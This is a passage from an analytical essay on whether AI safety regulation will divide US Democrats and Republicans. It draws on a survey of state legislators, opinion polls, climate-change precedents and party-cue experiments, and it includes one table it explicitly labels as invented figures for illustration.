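Issue ownership is the public's habit of trusting one party more than the other to handle an issue. The political scientist John Petrocik, who developed the idea in the 1990s, argued that candidates try to make elections about the issues their party owns. A party can own an issue even when both parties' voters want the same outcome. Voters of both parties may want less crime, for example, and still trust Republicans more to reduce it.

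Neither party owned AI as an issue when the technology was new, and which party comes to own it may depend on the older issue it gets tied to. Democrats are likely to own AI safety if politicians treat it as consumer protection, while Republicans are more likely to if it is treated as national defense. The party that owns the issue then has a reason to talk about it, and the other has a reason to avoid it. A law could then fail even if voters agreed on its content, because the other party would gain little by passing it.

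Issue ownership would matter less if voters trusted neither party on AI, or if their trust shifted with each new event. Leicht suggests that Democrats could blame an AI disaster on Trump's policies, which assumes that one event can shift voters' trust.

### How state legislators handled the first AI bills

In *How new issues become polarized*, Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff examined how these forces affected AI as a political issue. They emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states had completed it by early 2022. They also studied AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022.

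Legislators of both parties were worried about AI. Ninety-six percent wanted it carefully managed and 65 percent thought states should start regulating it immediately, with no significant partisan difference. The parties differed more over who should regulate AI and over its use in policing and war.

| Legislators' answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
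| Would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% | 9 points |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% | 29 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | −3 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating jobs | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% | 33 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 points |

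Republicans were about 31 points less likely to support building up the government's own AI expertise and gave much more weight to the views of private companies.

The survey supports only rough conclusions. About 2 percent of those invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. Nobody from California or Texas answered. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but only 54 percent of all state legislators. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a party gap smaller than about 18 points could easily be due to chance. The large gaps over police, weapons and formal regulation are therefore more reliable than the apparent agreement on everything else.

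Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn an AI bill into a party fight:

- **Problem definition**, or what the bill is supposed to fix. Secrecy worried both parties, while racial bias divided them.
- **Policy tool**, or what the bill makes people do. Republicans accepted notice and consent more readily than reporting duties or new regulators.
- **Stakeholders**, or who testifies and lobbies. Academics could reassure both parties. A contest between business and civil rights groups pushed legislators back to their usual sides.
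- **Policy area**, or which existing field the bill seems to belong to, such as criminal justice or education. Political scientists call such a field, with its regular participants and habits of argument, a subsystem.

An AI bill can often fit into several policy areas, so its supporters can look for the one where they expect the least resistance. The paper calls this "subsystem shopping". The clearest example is Idaho's 2019 law on the software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored the bill, which at first required proof that such tools were free of bias. In committee, supporters argued that the software could introduce racial bias, and Representative Hartgen denied that any such bias existed. A lobbyist for defense lawyers said that cash bail was the real injustice and that the bill would delay bail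 reform.

Chaney and his allies then stopped trying to prove bias and argued that people should at least be able to see inside the "black box". One ally was Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail. These companies lose business when courts use software to release people without bail, so an established industry was helping a Republican regulate AI. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. That made the bill look like a general rule about government computers instead of another fight over criminal justice, and some of its opponents became interested. The bill had barely made it out of committee, but without the bias requirement it passed unanimously.

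The other laws had a more mixed reception:

| Law | What it did | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2019 | Required notice and consent when AI reviews video interviews for jobs | Both in favor |
| Illinois, 2021 | Required employers to report applicants' race if AI alone decides who gets an interview | A small group of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Required insurers to test for discrimination and report the results | Along party lines |
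| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Republicans split |

The two Colorado laws show that strict rules do not always produce a party-line vote. The facial recognition law was strict and touched on race and policing, yet some Republicans who had loudly opposed the insurance bill a year earlier voted for it. Six academics testified in favor, and only two witnesses testified against. Ten insurance associations had opposed the insurance bill, while a dozen civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups had supported it, and no academic had testified.

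That comparison is suggestive, but the two bills differed in problem, tool, witnesses and policy area, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most. The researchers also studied only laws that passed, which they acknowledge leaves out any bill that party conflict defeated. This probably makes AI politics look more cooperative than it was, because a divisive bill could still pass in Colorado, where Democrats held the majority, but would usually fail in a legislature where each party controlled one chamber.

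The researchers suspect that some of the agreement they found was a "pseudo-consensus". In Illinois, Democrats may have accepted a weak rule as a first step, while Republicans may have accepted it to head off a stronger one. Democrats took the next step two years later and met Republican opposition. The researchers think the chance for cooperation has been shrinking since 2022 as AI companies coordinate their lobbying more and bills become more demanding.

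None of these laws dealt with catastrophic accidents or loss of control, so applying the findings to AI safety takes some guesswork. Concern about these dangers might stay bipartisan, as concern about black boxes did, because they are new and not part of either party's existing disputes. Agreement on remedies is less likely. A duty to publish safety plans resembles the soft rules that Republicans accepted, but mandatory audits and a new federal regulator involve the two things on which the parties differed by about 30 points. Frontier safety also has no obvious equivalent of the bail companies, although banks and insurers might take on that role if AI-aided attacks became expensive for them.

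The survey also gives O'Brian's theory some support. When the researchers looked for patterns across 12 questions, the main divide set innovation against ethics and regulation, and it had little to do with party. These legislators had no existing party split on worry about AI, but they did have one on formal regulation, because the parties already disagreed about the size of government.

### Climate change and the Democratic messenger

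Climate change is the obvious precedent for a technical warning becoming a party dispute. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to act on the greenhouse effect. Since the 1990s, Republican voters have become much more skeptical of climate science. Merkley and Stecula (2020) tried to find out why in *Party Cues in the News*.

Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate skepticism, by year from 1986 to 2014 and by quarter from 2001. They then used software to search news coverage from the same years for possible causes of the skepticism, including messages from politicians of each party. Changes in skepticism were associated with messages from party leaders, most strongly with those from Democrats, even among Republicans. They concluded that many Republicans were reacting against Democratic leaders, which they call a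 backlash.

A correlation between polls and news coverage cannot prove the backlash account. The yearly series has only 29 points and the quarterly one at most 56, and Democrats may have spoken up more when the issue was becoming contentious for other reasons. Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment with party cues on 3,000 Americans, and they report that it adds causal evidence. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so the sample does not represent the country. The experiment makes the backlash account more believable but does not show how much of the climate divide backlash explains.

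The better-known explanation blames the fossil fuel industry and the conservative think tanks that spread doubt about the science. *AI safety can't afford a second cause* gives a version of it. An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research center, replies that even conservative news outlets had a mixed record, and that Republicans mostly heard about climate change from Democrats calling for action. Both causes could have been at work, since an industry campaign is more effective on people who already distrust those calling for action. If the backlash mattered most, supporters of AI limits should want Republicans to speak for them, but if industry money mattered most, quieter Democrats would have made little difference.

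### Could loud Democratic support turn Republicans against AI limits?

AI safety could divide the parties the way gun control has, and the risk will grow if Democrats hold prominent hearings on AI in Congress. Republicans who have given AI little thought may soon hear about its dangers mainly from Democrats attacking Trump. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, treats party leaders' public statements as critically important to how the climate dispute developed.

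The strongest reason to doubt that AI safety will divide the parties is that Republicans also hear warnings about AI from their own side. Hawley and the 17 governors who opposed the block on state laws give Republican voters a way to favor AI rules without siding with Democrats. But their dissent doesn't guarantee that the party will follow them. Senator John McCain sponsored limits on greenhouse gases and won the Republican presidential nomination in 2008, and the party still turned against such limits.

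Limits on carbon threatened jobs in coal and oil regions and could raise anyone's fuel bill, while a law on frontier AI developers would directly burden a few technology companies that many conservatives already dislike. Opponents would have to persuade voters that the law harms them personally, perhaps by arguing that it helps China.

People may also rely less on cues about AI than they did about climate change, because they use chatbots, worry about their jobs or live near a planned data center. Tesler's result on evolution shows that some beliefs do not depend on political news. But people learn little about catastrophic risk from these everyday experiences with AI, and on that question most of them depend on experts and politicians as much as they did for climate science.

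A backlash against AI safety might differ from the one on climate. Merkley and Stecula measured doubts about climate science, but a Republican can believe AI is dangerous and still reject a law because Democrats wrote it. The 2021–22 survey of state legislators suggests this is possible, since the parties had similar views of the risks but differed widely on formal regulation.

If Republican voters turn against AI limits, it will be hard to say whether they were reacting against Democrats or following Trump, because both are sending cues at once. The clearest test would be a proposal that Democrats promote loudly and Trump ignores. A fall in Republican support for it would point to a backlash against Democrats. If support fell only after Trump objected, that would suggest voters were following him, and Democrats would have little to gain from keeping quiet.

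## What opinion polls show about Republican and Democratic voters

Democratic and Republican voters mostly agree about AI. Majorities of both think it is moving too fast and want the government to regulate it more. The Democratic majority is usually larger, though, and the party gap in recent polls ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 points, depending on the question.

### How the question changes the gap

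Republicans and Democrats differ most when pollsters ask how fast AI is moving or whether the government is doing enough. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the views of 1,320 adults in June and July on whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In October, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) asked 1,000 likely voters in Georgia whether the government should do more to regulate AI or leave companies to regulate themselves.

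Republican and Democratic voters differ less on other questions. Fox News (2026) asked voters in May whether AI rules should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first. YouGov (2026) asked about the speed of AI around the start of June, in wording similar to AP-NORC's. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors caution, asked about a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, and the Fort Worth Star-Telegram published the results in *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cites an earlier poll by the same institute, which asked whether a careful, controlled approach to AI was better than moving as fast as possible.

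| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia) | 82% | 61% | 21 points |
| Government should review advanced models before release | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| Protecting the public comes before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
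| AI is advancing too quickly (May–June 2026) | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| A careful approach is better than moving as fast as possible (July 2024) | 75% | 75% | 0 points |

Small differences between these rows may be due to sampling error. Annenberg interviewed 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans, and with groups of that size, chance can shift the party gap by about 7 points either way. If the parties did not differ at all, the poll could still show a gap of 5 or 6 points, but not plausibly one of 22.

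The wording of the questions explains much of the rest. Fox News asked people to rank two goals, and protecting the public appeals to nearly everyone. Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record, and with Trump in office Republicans have a reason to judge it favorably. Thirty-one percent of Republicans said the government had done about the right amount, compared with 12 percent of Democrats. Only 9 percent of Republicans and 8 percent of Democrats said it had done too much. So the parties disagree over whether current AI regulation is enough, but few people in either party want less of it, whereas nearly a third of Republicans now want looser gun laws.

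The large difference between the partisan gaps that YouGov and AP-NORC found on the speed of AI is harder to explain. Democrats were 5 points more likely to say "too fast" in AP-NORC's poll than in YouGov's, and Republicans were 12 points less likely. Several serious AI incidents came to light between the two polls, and Trump argued against slowing down, so some Republicans may have changed their minds. But the pollsters also drew their samples separately, and two polls are not enough to distinguish a change in opinion from a difference in method. The national figure had hardly moved since February, when Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* found that 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 64 percent in AP-NORC's poll.

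On the general questions, the party gap on AI is slightly larger than the 17-point gap Gallup found on guns in 2001 and less than a third of today's 73-point gap. For specific rules, the fairest comparison is between pre-release review and background checks for private gun sales, which both have a 12-point gap. Congress never passed universal background checks, so a gap that small does not guarantee a law.

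### Voters differ more over regulation than over risk

Annenberg also broke its results down by how often people use AI, which helps to show when party matters and when experience does. In the summer of 2026, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. That is a difference of 25 points, while the parties were only 5 points apart. On whether the government had done too little, the pattern reversed, with a difference of 8 points between non-users and heavy users and 22 between the parties. (In the spring, AI use made a difference of only 12 points to what people expected, so its exact effect is uncertain.)

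The state legislators surveyed in 2021–22 showed a similar pattern, which fits O'Brian's theory that new issues split along older divides, in this case the one over the size of government. But Republicans may instead be defending a Republican administration. Either explanation would produce the same answers while Trump is president. If Republicans were still 20 points less likely than Democrats to want more AI regulation once a Democrat was president, that would favor the size-of-government explanation.

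Some harms from AI do divide the parties. Annenberg asked whether AI's effect on 13 areas of life would be positive or negative over the next ten years, covering some areas in the spring and others in the summer. These are seven of them:

| Area | Democrats expecting harm | Republicans expecting harm | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
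| Accuracy of online news | 57% | 45% | 12 points |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 points |
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 points |
| Mental health | 52% | 46% | 6 points |
| Medical research | 17% | 13% | 4 points |

The environment unsurprisingly comes first, since it was already a partisan issue. Majorities in both parties worry about privacy and children's safety.

Polling on jobs supports the survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, which found that beliefs about who gains and who loses from AI already follow party lines. Democrats expect more harm to employment in general than Republicans do, and they also worry more about their own work. In Annenberg's spring survey, 35 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans feared losing their job or working hours to AI. An Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026) found a smaller gap, with 40 percent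 of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans expecting AI to hurt their career opportunities and wages. But AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties want the government to make protecting workers a priority. The parties may stop agreeing once there is an actual proposal, such as a tax on companies that replace staff with software.

Annenberg's 13 areas don't include catastrophic accidents or the loss of human control over a system. The best recent evidence on those comes from AP-NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow reports that the figures for Democrats and Republicans were similar. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that in July 2023, three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The AI Policy Institute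 sponsored that poll, and it came before most politicians had said anything about the subject, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a description of voters now.

### China and the cost of caution

Republicans and Democrats agree less when a question involves other countries. In AP-NORC's poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competing with countries like China a high priority. Fox News found in May that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

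Republicans look less isolationist when polls give them more choices. Gallup and SCSP, a group that works on technology and national security, asked people whether the United States should develop AI with a broad coalition of allies, a small group of its closest allies, or no partners. Fifty-eight percent of Democrats chose the broad coalition, compared with 30 percent of Republicans, but only 19 percent of Republicans wanted the country to develop AI on its own. Many Republicans who reject "coordination" in a two-way question would apparently accept working with a small group of close allies. Sponsors of a safety treaty could therefore lose Republicans by describing it as global governance and keep some of them by describing it as an alliance.

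Answers to questions about racing China depend just as much on wording. The July 2024 poll that Public Citizen cites described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a hawk could choose it too. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China. Republicans were more willing than Democrats to choose rapid advancement, but most of them still preferred careful development.

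The Politico poll that Goddard summarized found a closer split than the Fox News poll. The Fox News question cited China as a reason to hurry, while Politico's presented falling behind as a consequence of caution. Opponents of an AI safety law will want to frame the choice as Politico did. Supporters would do better to deny that their rules would slow AI development, which is more believable if the law requires incident reports than if it requires licenses.

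When Annenberg asked in the spring how AI would affect "U.S. competition with China," 40 percent of Republicans expected a negative effect and only 4 percent a positive one. But the question was ambiguous. Some may have thought America would lose, while others may only have expected the rivalry to become more dangerous, so the result is not clear evidence that Republicans doubt America will win the race.

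### Which gaps are growing

The longest series of polls on AI is Pew's, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited in June 2025. Concern among Democrats had risen from 31 percent in 2021 and 46 percent in 2023, while concern among Republicans, who used to be the more worried party, had fallen from 59 percent in 2023.

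Pew's figure for all adults was 52 percent in June 2026 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*) and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since 2023. A flat national average can hide the early stages of partisan sorting, as it did on guns.

Confidence in regulators has changed even more. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares 2024 with February 2026. A negative gap in the table below means that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give that answer.

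| Answer | Earlier party gap | Later party gap |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | −13 points (2023) | 1 point (2025) |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | −16 points (2024) | 13 points (2026) |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | −1 point (2024) | 12 points (2026) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 24 points (spring 2026) | 22 points (summer 2026) |
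| Opposed to new data centers in their area | 18 points (spring 2026) | 15 points (summer 2026) |
| AI will affect the country badly | 7 points (spring 2026) | 5 points (summer 2026) |

The 29-point swing on the government's ability to regulate AI is the largest in the table, but it probably reflects the change of president more than views about AI. Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Trump was in 2026, and people tend to trust a government run by their own party. Distrust rose 20 points among Democrats and fell 9 points among Republicans. Other Pew results support this explanation. In March 2025, according to Anderson and Bishop, only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, but 54 percent trusted the European Union to do it, so Democrats had not lost faith in regulation itself. Among Republicans, 54 percent trusted the United States and 33 percent trusted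 the European Union.

In 2024 about 60 percent of each party doubted that companies would develop AI responsibly. By 2026 the figure was 65 percent among Democrats and 53 percent among Republicans. A change of president does not explain this gap so easily, because the same companies were building AI under Biden. But technology executives became visibly friendlier with Trump between 2024 and 2026, which could have raised Republicans' trust and lowered Democrats'. If so, this gap is closer to the gun pattern than anything else in the table, since people's views of an industry would depend on which politicians its executives are friendly with.

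All three gaps between Republicans and Democrats in Annenberg's surveys shrank by 2 or 3 points between March and June, well within sampling error. But a slow process like the one on guns could be under way without showing up in four months. Pew's longer series therefore deserve more weight in judging whether voters are sorting by party, even though neither of the two in which the gap widened most asks about a particular rule.

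### Data centers

Opposition to data centers is growing in both parties. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans opposed building new ones in their area. By summer, opposition had risen to 69 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. Support among Republicans fell from 28 percent to 19 percent.

Opposition among Republican voters rose 15 points in about four months, too much to be chance, while a Republican president was supporting the AI industry. This is some of the best evidence that Republican voters do not simply copy their leaders on AI. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, and their answers shifted by nearly the same amount as the national totals, so people were changing their minds. Polling different people each time cannot establish that.

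Voters may be slower to follow a party when a problem is close to home. In Georgia, 79 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans opposed additional data centers in general, a gap of 32 points. Annenberg found a gap of 15 points when it asked people about data centers in their own area. Georgia may differ from the rest of the country, but some Republicans may also accept data centers as long as they don't have to live near one.

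Saunders finds more opposition to data centers in Republican and rural places than in Democratic cities. That finding and these figures can both be true, because a count of local protests measures something different from a national poll. Developers often want cheap land outside cities, so residents of Republican areas have more projects to fight, while Democrats are more likely to tell a pollster that they dislike data centers.

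Opposition to data centers is also a poor measure of opinion on AI safety. The Georgia voters who objected to them cited the environment, nearby residents' quality of life, and water and electricity use. A law that solved those problems would remove the most popular complaint about the AI industry without changing frontier models.

### State laws and preemption

Support for state regulation of AI ranges from 15 to 39 percent in three national polls, mostly because the polls offered different choices. Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states, and a third were not sure. Fox News gave voters a longer list in December 2025, the month of Trump's executive order against state AI laws, and they split among the technology industry (28 percent), the states (26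 percent), Congress (24 percent) and the president (11 percent). In May, Fox News let people assign responsibility to more than one group, and 39 percent gave the states a great deal of it.

Annenberg's result does not show that voters want Congress to block state laws, though supporters of preemption could cite it. People who want federal minimum standards that states can exceed would choose a federal lead, as would people who want a federal limit on how strict state laws can be. Pollsters would learn more by describing a state law and what, if anything, would replace it, then asking whether Congress should cancel the state law.

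Republican voters have also not united behind their leaders on whether the federal government or the states should lead on AI regulation. Trump and House Republicans have tried to override state AI laws, yet fewer Republicans than Democrats wanted the federal government to lead (47 percent against 57). In each party, 15 percent wanted the states to lead. More Republicans than Democrats were unsure (37 percent against 28), which suggests that many either had not heard that their party had a position or were torn between Trump and the older conservative preference for state power.

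### Neither party owns the issue

Voters do not trust either party much on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 percent said Democrats would handle it better, 21 percent said Republicans would, and 39 percent trusted neither. By Petrocik's theory of issue ownership, neither party yet owned AI a few weeks before the midterm elections. An NBC News poll in March also found that voters trusted neither party to handle AI adequately (The Washington Times, 2026).

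Only about half of the people who identify with a party preferred their own on AI, and roughly three in ten said neither party was better equipped to handle it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press for the story that Trump's opposition to regulation frustrated her, but she did not think Democrats would do better and expected them mainly to "tout" the issue. In the same poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. If many of them share Stewart's doubts about Democrats, their disapproval of Trump may not lead them to trust Democrats on AI.

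A different question makes AI look far more partisan. In April, Fox News (2026) asked which party would handle AI better, and 51 percent chose Democrats while 46 percent chose Republicans, leaving almost nobody undecided. Among Republicans, 84 percent chose their own party and 13 percent chose the Democrats. Without a prominent "neither" option, people fall back on the party they usually support. AP-NORC's version better measures what people believe about AI, but Fox News' version may better predict how they will vote, since a ballot seldom offers a serious third choice.

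### Age can matter more than party

Age divided voters more than party did on whether to put protecting the public ahead of innovation. In the May poll by Fox News, 88 percent of voters aged 65 and over put protecting the public first, compared with 66 percent of those under 30. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 6 points. Older voters were also more likely to call federal action on AI urgent, by 84 percent to 69.

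Young people seem worried about AI but without much faith that regulation will help. Pew found that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026. In Annenberg's summer survey, 70 percent of them opposed new data centers in their area, a higher share than in any older group.

The disagreement between generations over AI safety is modest evidence that the issue won't divide the parties the way gun control has. Both parties have many old and many young voters, which makes it harder for either party to take one clear side. This effect would fade if younger Republicans came to agree with their party's leaders and younger Democrats with theirs.

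### Who pays for the polls

Advocacy groups commission many of the polls quoted in arguments about AI. The AI Policy Institute wants stricter safety rules. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, have their own reasons to show that the public wants limits on AI companies. These motives don't make their numbers false, but a sponsor chooses which questions to ask and which results to publish.

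The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) illustrates the strengths and weaknesses of such polls. It paired most policy options with the best objection to each and tested several questions in more than one wording, which is a more demanding test than simply asking people whether they favor safety. It concludes that voters prefer required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban, and it calls partisan differences "negligible."

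That conclusion about partisan differences is too strong. The margin of error for the whole sample is 4.2 points, and if each party made up about two fifths of it, chance could hide a party gap of around 9 points. The choice between no rules, required safeguards and a ban also groups a very wide range of opinion under the middle option. A Republican who wants companies to publish a safety plan and a Democrat who wants a licensing agency could both choose required safeguards but oppose each other's bills. Independent pollsters have also found party gaps of more than 20 points on how much the government should do. The institute's broader claim is better supported, because Fox News, Annenberg and AP-NORC all find that majorities in both parties favor more caution or more regulation.

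### Easy answers and weak opinions

People can support a goal in a poll without giving up anything for it. AP-NORC asked about each priority separately, so respondents could rate human control, jobs, economic growth and innovation all as highly important. About half of adults rated innovation that way, with little difference between the parties. Some of them must therefore want both strict control and rapid progress, and the poll cannot show which they would choose if a law made them pick. Gun background checks also polled well before Maine voters rejected them.

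Most of these questions don't say who supports a bill, which voters will also learn. The Georgia poll asked about "the U.S. government" without mentioning Trump or Democrats in Congress. If some Republicans who said yes would oppose a Democratic bill, then 61 percent is closer to a campaign's maximum starting support than to the support it could count on.

Many opinions about AI are not firmly held. Annenberg measured how closely people's spring answers matched their summer answers, on a scale where 1 means that everyone kept the same relative position and 0 means the first answer was no guide to the second. The score was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for data centers. Real changes of mind and careless answers both lower these scores, but opinions tied to a person's identity should be steadier. Zaller would expect such opinions to move once people hear clear signals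 from their party. Annenberg's published tables separate people by party and by AI use, but not by party and attention to politics together, so they cannot show whether the most attentive voters are already dividing by party.

Salience, or how much an issue affects people's votes, is hard to judge from an issue poll. Seventy-seven percent of voters told Fox News in May that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But they were answering a question about AI, and people can call an issue urgent without voting on it. The November exit poll is better evidence, because it asked people who had just voted whether AI and data centers had mattered to their choice. A senator deciding on an AI safety bill needs to know how many of the 58 percent of Republicans who want more regulation would remember a vote against the bill. If few would, the senator can safely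 listen to donors or to Trump instead.

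## What experiments on party cues show

Most Republicans want more AI regulation, but polls cannot show how many of them would still support a particular bill after Trump attacked it. Researchers can estimate this with a cue experiment, in which they tell some people where a party or leader stands on a policy, tell others nothing, and compare the two groups' support for the policy.

### How a cue experiment works

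A computer randomly assigns each participant to one version of a question. One group might read only that a bill would make frontier developers pass an outside audit before releasing a model, while another also reads a sentence saying that Trump opposes the bill. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in age, income and interest in politics. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the added sentence caused the difference.

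The figures below are invented. They suppose that 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans read each version.

| Version (invented figures) | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| "President Trump opposes this bill" | 82% | 49% | 33 points |
| Effect of the cue | +6 points | −15 points | +21 points |

With groups of this size, chance could shift the 15-point effect by about 4 points either way. Both versions describe the same policy, so Trump's name accounts for the whole increase in the party gap. Part of that increase comes from Democrats, who in this example like the bill more once they learn that Trump dislikes it.

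A poll comparing people who had heard Trump's view with people who hadn't might not show whether hearing it changed their opinions, because those who had heard it probably follow politics more closely and might have held different opinions anyway. Merkley and Stecula ran their climate experiment to avoid a similar problem.

### How far Republicans follow Trump

A Republican who agrees with Trump may be following him or may simply be conservative. The political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope could separate the two because Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. In a 2019 experiment, they told some people that he held the liberal position on a policy and others that he held the conservative one. Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held, and so did strong conservatives. Democrats also followed Barack Obama, though the evidence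 for this was weaker.

In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) then asked whether people resist cues on issues they care about. Before the 2018 midterm elections, they asked 978 people how much they cared about each of 20 issues. After the elections, they asked the same people for their positions on those issues, randomly adding a liberal Trump cue, a conservative one or none. They scored each answer as 1 for supporting the liberal position, 0 for "don't know" and −1 for opposing it. On this scale, an effect of 0.20 is equivalent to 10 in every 100 people switching sides.

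| Cue given to Republicans | Effect on those who cared "not at all" | Effect on those who cared "very much" |
|---|---|---|
| Trump takes the liberal position | 0.32 toward the liberal side | 0.22 toward the liberal side |
| Trump takes the conservative position | 0.06 toward the conservative side | 0.18 toward the conservative side |

Caring about an issue made Republicans less willing to follow Trump to the left and more willing to follow him to the right. The figures for people who didn't care are imprecise because only 3 percent of all answers were in that category, and the 0.06 figure could be due to chance.

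Many advocates hope that voters who care about AI will stick to their views when their party objects. Barber and Pope's results suggest that this depends on whether Republicans see an AI safety law as liberal. If they do, perhaps because it regulates business, Trump's opposition is a conservative cue, and those who care most about AI may be the quickest to follow it. If they see the law as protecting families from Silicon Valley, his opposition goes against their instincts, and caring about AI should help them resist it.

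The size of these effects matters as much as their direction. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 64 percent of Republicans wanted the government to review advanced models before release. Suppose Trump attacked that rule and the effect was 0.18, so that 9 Republicans in every 100 switched sides. Support among Republicans would fall to 55 percent, and if Democrats did not move, the party gap would grow from 12 to 21 points. That would make the rule more partisan, but most Republicans would still favor it. (This is only a rough guide, because nobody has shown that cues on AI work as strongly as cues on the 20 issues in the experiment.)

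The experiment also can't show whether Republicans were following Trump personally or would follow any Republican president. Barber and Pope doubt that anyone can fully separate the two, because a president always carries a party label. If Republicans were following Trump personally, their opinions on AI could become less fixed after he leaves office in January 2029.

### What Trump's name is worth

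In October 2025, the polling firm Public First tried to measure party loyalty in a test for POLITICO. It showed 2,051 adults pairs of hypothetical bills, described only by measurable effects, such as a change in taxes or grocery prices, and by who supported or opposed them. The firm could express the value of an endorsement in dollars by seeing how large a tax increase people would accept in a bill that one side supported.

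Newsmax (2025) reports that the typical Trump voter would pay about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that Trump supported, but only $27 for one that other Republicans endorsed without him. People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 would pay $61 for a bill that Democrats backed, and would accept a Trump-backed bill only if it cut their taxes by at least $33. The two groups would therefore pay nearly the same amount to support their own side. The report's claim that Republicans would pay almost twice as much as Democrats compares the $65 Trump voters would pay to support him with the $33 Harris voters would give up to oppose him.

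The typical Trump supporter would also turn down a tax cut if Trump and other Republicans opposed the bill, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025).

These results suggest that Senator Hawley and Republican governors might not be able to keep Republican voters in favor of AI rules that Trump opposes. Their support probably helps, and Barber and Pope cite a 2020 study by Agadjanian in which conflicting messages from within a party weakened the effect of its cues. But if Trump's opposition sways voters about as much as his support does, it would outweigh an endorsement from other Republicans.

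The dollar figures probably overstate how much party cues would affect support for a real AI bill. Public First deliberately removed the substance of each policy, so people had little to judge besides its price and its supporters. An audit requirement for AI developers would give them substance to judge as well. Nobody had to pay the extra taxes, either, and someone who likes Trump may name a high figure just to show it.

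A later POLITICO experiment, described in Liberty Nation's *The Flip Side of a Trump Endorsement*, had voters choose between two imaginary House candidates, one backed by Trump and one opposed by him. Trump's 2024 voters were 22 percent more likely to choose the candidate he backed, while Harris voters were 55 percent less likely to. Political Wire's *Trump’s Endorsement Can Backfire in Swing Districts* (2026) quotes POLITICO's conclusion that in close races, backing from many prominent politicians and interest groups could lose candidates of either party more votes than it wins.

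In the candidate test, dislike of Trump was stronger than loyalty to him. In the test with bills, Harris voters' dislike of Trump had only about half as much effect as their loyalty to Democrats. People may react more strongly against a person they could elect than against a bill. Neither comparison measures whether Republicans turn against a rule because Democrats support it.

### Whose corrections people believe

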